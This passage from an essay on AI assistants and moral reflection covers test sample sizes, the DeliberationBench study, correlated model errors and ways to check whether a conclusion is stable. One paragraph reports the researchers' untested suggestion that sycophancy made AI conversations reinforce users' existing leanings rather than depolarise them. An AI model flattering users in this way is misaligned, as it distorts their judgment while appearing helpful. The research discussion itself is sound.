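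This is reassuring about assistants that slip opinions into other subjects, but less so about moral reflection, because the deliberator raises the question herself and discusses it at length. Her conversation is probably closer to the open one, though an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to change her mind.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a designer wants to know whether it matters which consideration comes last. She recruits people who are undecided about the tenth and asks each for a rating from 0 to 10. A coin toss decides whether a scripted assistant ends with the lives saved or with the cost of a mother's care. Everyone hears the same four considerations, then gives a second rating.

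The number of people she needs in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 16 × (s/d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the smallest gap between the groups that she wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means that if order makes no difference, the test will give a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, the chance that the test will detect a gap of size d if there is one. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups.

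If the standard deviation is 2 points and the smallest gap worth detecting is 0.5 points, a researcher needs 16 × (2 / 0.5)² = 256 people per group, or 512 in total. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many people.

| Smallest gap to detect | People per group | If first and second ratings correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 64 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 131 |
| 0.3 | 711 | 363 |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 3,264 |

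The last column applies if she uses the first ratings to adjust for differences from before the conversation. This adjustment multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two ratings. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, r was 0.94, which would reduce 256 people to about 30. But those participants had probably held their opinions on feminism for years. People who are still working out a moral question will be less consistent, so planning for 256 is safer.

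With 256 people per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.35 points. If the designer finds a gap of 0.1, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.45. She can rule out a half-point effect, but she can't say that order has no effect. With only 50 people per group, she could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 1.1 points, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that none exists. If a half-point gap shrinks to 0.3 by the follow-up, she needs follow-up answers from 711 people per group to detect it.

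Yes-or-no conclusions need larger groups. A researcher needs nearly 400 people per group to distinguish an assistant that leads 60% of people to say yes from one that leads 50% to. Testing all 24 orders of four considerations, with 256 people each, would take 6,144 people. She could instead form four groups according to which consideration comes last and shuffle the other three, which would take 1,024 people.

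### DeliberationBench

A designer who finds that an assistant influenced users' conclusions still has to decide whether that influence was bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI system by whether it changes opinions in the same directions as a deliberative poll. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if people had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts with competing views, and then answer the survey again. People may agree that this process is a fair way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

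Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, fossil fuels, voting and how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, all now superseded: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with their model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. The suggested opening message asked the model to be a "discussion partner". This setup is much closer to ordinary reflection than an experiment in which the AI argues for an assigned position.

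People's ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the general policy questions and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. For both topics, the average shifts across proposals correlated with those in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues found no such correlation among people who had discussed travel, but that group was only a third as large, so its average shifts were noisier and a correlation would have been harder to detect.

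Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not depolarise opinion. In the polls on general policy, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 and the gap between the parties hardly changed. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but they did not test this. The rise in spread might also be due to chance, since it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group. If the rise is real, the assistants may have strengthened people's existing leanings.

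The experiment found no significant overall difference in how the six models influenced opinions, although people rated some models as much more enjoyable and accurate than others. But each model discussed each of the 12 topics with only about 43 people. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 2, a test of that size could reliably detect a difference between two models on one topic only if it were at least about 1.2 points. The models may have been similar, but the result is weaker evidence of that than readers might expect from a sample of 4,088.

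Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard, as Hewitt and colleagues admit. Experts select the briefing materials, and nobody can do that without some point of view. Using a poll to judge an assistant's selection of information therefore means comparing it with another selection, though people with different opinions have usually had a chance to check the experts' choices. Poll results also go out of date, and a model that gives better information than the briefing did might move people in the opposite direction from the poll.

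In a later account, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that they have to assume a different sample of citizens would have shifted in much the same way. They also note that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning, and do not recommend training models to achieve a high correlation.

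People in a deliberative poll on policy change their minds partly because they learn facts, such as what a tax or a power plant would do. In moral reflection, the woman may already know the facts and still have to decide how much her mother's claim on her matters. No poll covers her situation, and one that did would report the average shift of a representative sample. She could reflect carefully and finish far from that average, and an assistant could determine her conclusion even if it matched the average. Comparison with group deliberation is more useful as a rough warning sign. If people who discuss charity with an assistant regularly move in the opposite direction from people who discuss it in balanced groups, the developer should find out why.

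### Consulting several assistants

If models influence people in similar ways, asking several of them gives a person less independent advice than it seems to. Kroner Dale and colleagues call the similarity encouraging, since it suggests that no single model was pushing users in a peculiar direction. But a bias shared by all six models would also make their influence similar, and comparing them only with one another would not reveal it, however strongly they all influenced people.

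*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models that did have instructions to persuade. Four models raised support by 19 to 22 percentage points on a question about college tuition for illegal immigrants, compared with a group that watched an unrelated video. Comparing the models only with each other would have shown a difference of less than four points and missed most of the influence.

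Evidence from questions with known answers suggests how much independence a person loses. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If k advisers have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

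k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent advisers, and no number of such models would be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

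Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure for them. There are signs, though, that models share a narrow range of values. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten values accounted for 81.6% of the values that models mentioned when judging everyday dilemmas, but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, from a small sample of responses, that different companies' models differ systematically in how they weigh moral concerns such as loyalty. Consulting a second company's model may therefore help somewhat.

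In the example of the tenth, three assistants that all raise the considerations people cite most often would each leave the woman with a 65% chance of saying yes, and none would mention her mother. She might take their agreement as confirmation. A cousin who knows the family could add more than a fourth assistant would.

### One person cannot start again

Everything so far concerns groups, but the woman wants to know whether her own conclusion depended on the assistant. The direct test would be for her to start her reflection over with a different assistant. She can only approximate this, because she has already heard the first assistant's arguments.

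Experiments on similar people can only put limits on the chance that the assistant settled her conclusion, and those limits can be very wide. Suppose 65% of women like her say yes after using one version of the assistant, 50% say yes after using another, and she used the first and said yes. At least 23% of the women who said yes after the first version would have said no after the second, because otherwise more than 50% would have said yes after the second. But the share could be as high as 77% if the second version would also have led many women who said no after the first to say yes.

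An AI system might instead predict how she would have responded to other material. Researchers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer questions as a particular person would, based on detailed information about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the real people on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins can reproduce an experiment's average result while revealing little about which people differ from that average, which is what she needs to know.

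Predicting changes of mind is difficult too. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on replies to opinions posted on Reddit. Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind. The models misclassified 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded more to new points.

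Simulated users may still help a developer decide which versions to test on real people, as Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to do. Better predictions would have a drawback for the woman, because a system that could reliably tell her what would have changed her mind could also use that information to change it.

Her most practical substitute is to return to the question later with different considerations. Suppose her first conversation covered the lives saved, the comfortable givers, her lack of responsibility for the poverty and the people she respects, which gave her a 65% chance of saying yes. A month later, she asks an assistant with no record of that conversation to discuss her mother's care, the drowning child, the worry that accepting the argument would require far more of her, and her high income. Someone who heard only these four considerations would have a 40% chance of saying yes,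 but she still remembers the first four, so her chance is 55%.

If she changes her mind, she has learned that her first conclusion was fragile. Reaching the same conclusion again is weaker evidence that it was stable, because people tend to stand by what they have already said. She can make the second attempt more informative by choosing material that favours the other side and by not rereading the old summary first. This takes an evening or two, which is reasonable for a lifelong pledge but too long for most daily questions.

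### What to do when a conclusion fails

A conclusion fails a test if it changes when the assistant makes a different but equally reasonable choice. It may still be right, but the person who reached it has less reason to rely on it.

The most informative response is to find which of the assistant's choices the outcome depends on. A developer can test selection, order, wording and the summary at once by making two versions of each, which gives 16 combinations. Assigning 32 people to each combination takes 512 people. This is enough because each of the four choices still divides them into two groups of 256. However, the test may miss choices that matter only together, such as vivid wording that has an effect only when it comes last. Detecting a joint effect of the same size takes about four times as many people.

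*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) offers a way to locate the change within a conversation by asking people for their belief at several points, not just before and after. However, each report gives them another answer to defend. The woman can more simply ask herself which consideration would reverse her decision if it turned out to be false. If it is the cost of her mother's care, she can get a quote from a care home. This takes an afternoon, but she may name the wrong consideration, because people are often wrong about what influenced them.

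An assistant can also report a range. It might tell her that between 35% and 65% of people in her position said yes, depending on which reasonable set of considerations they heard. This takes little extra work once someone has run the tests, and it stops her from mistaking one conversation's result for a settled answer. But she still has to decide what to do, and she may simply pick the end of the range she prefers. The range also covers only the versions that the developer thought to test.

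If the decision allows it, a person can postpone the steps she can't undo. A daughter who has decided that her father should move into a care home could arrange a month's trial stay before selling his house. The trial costs a month's fees, and meanwhile the house may lose value or the permanent place may go to someone else. Waiting also favours the option that leaves things as they are. If she postpones the trial stay as well, her father remains in the house where he has fallen twice at night.

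Finally, she could act on only the part of her conclusion that is the same in every version, much as Carlsmith would rely on what a person's possible idealised selves agree about. Perhaps the woman concludes in some versions that she must give a tenth of her income and in others that a hundredth is enough, but never that she may give nothing. She could then start with a hundredth. On an income of $60,000, that is $600 a year instead of $6,000, so if she does owe the tenth, the strangers lose $5,400 every year she waits. The rule therefore tends to favour undemanding conclusions. One badly designed version can also rule out a sound conclusion, so the designer should decide which versions count as reasonable before seeing what people conclude from them.
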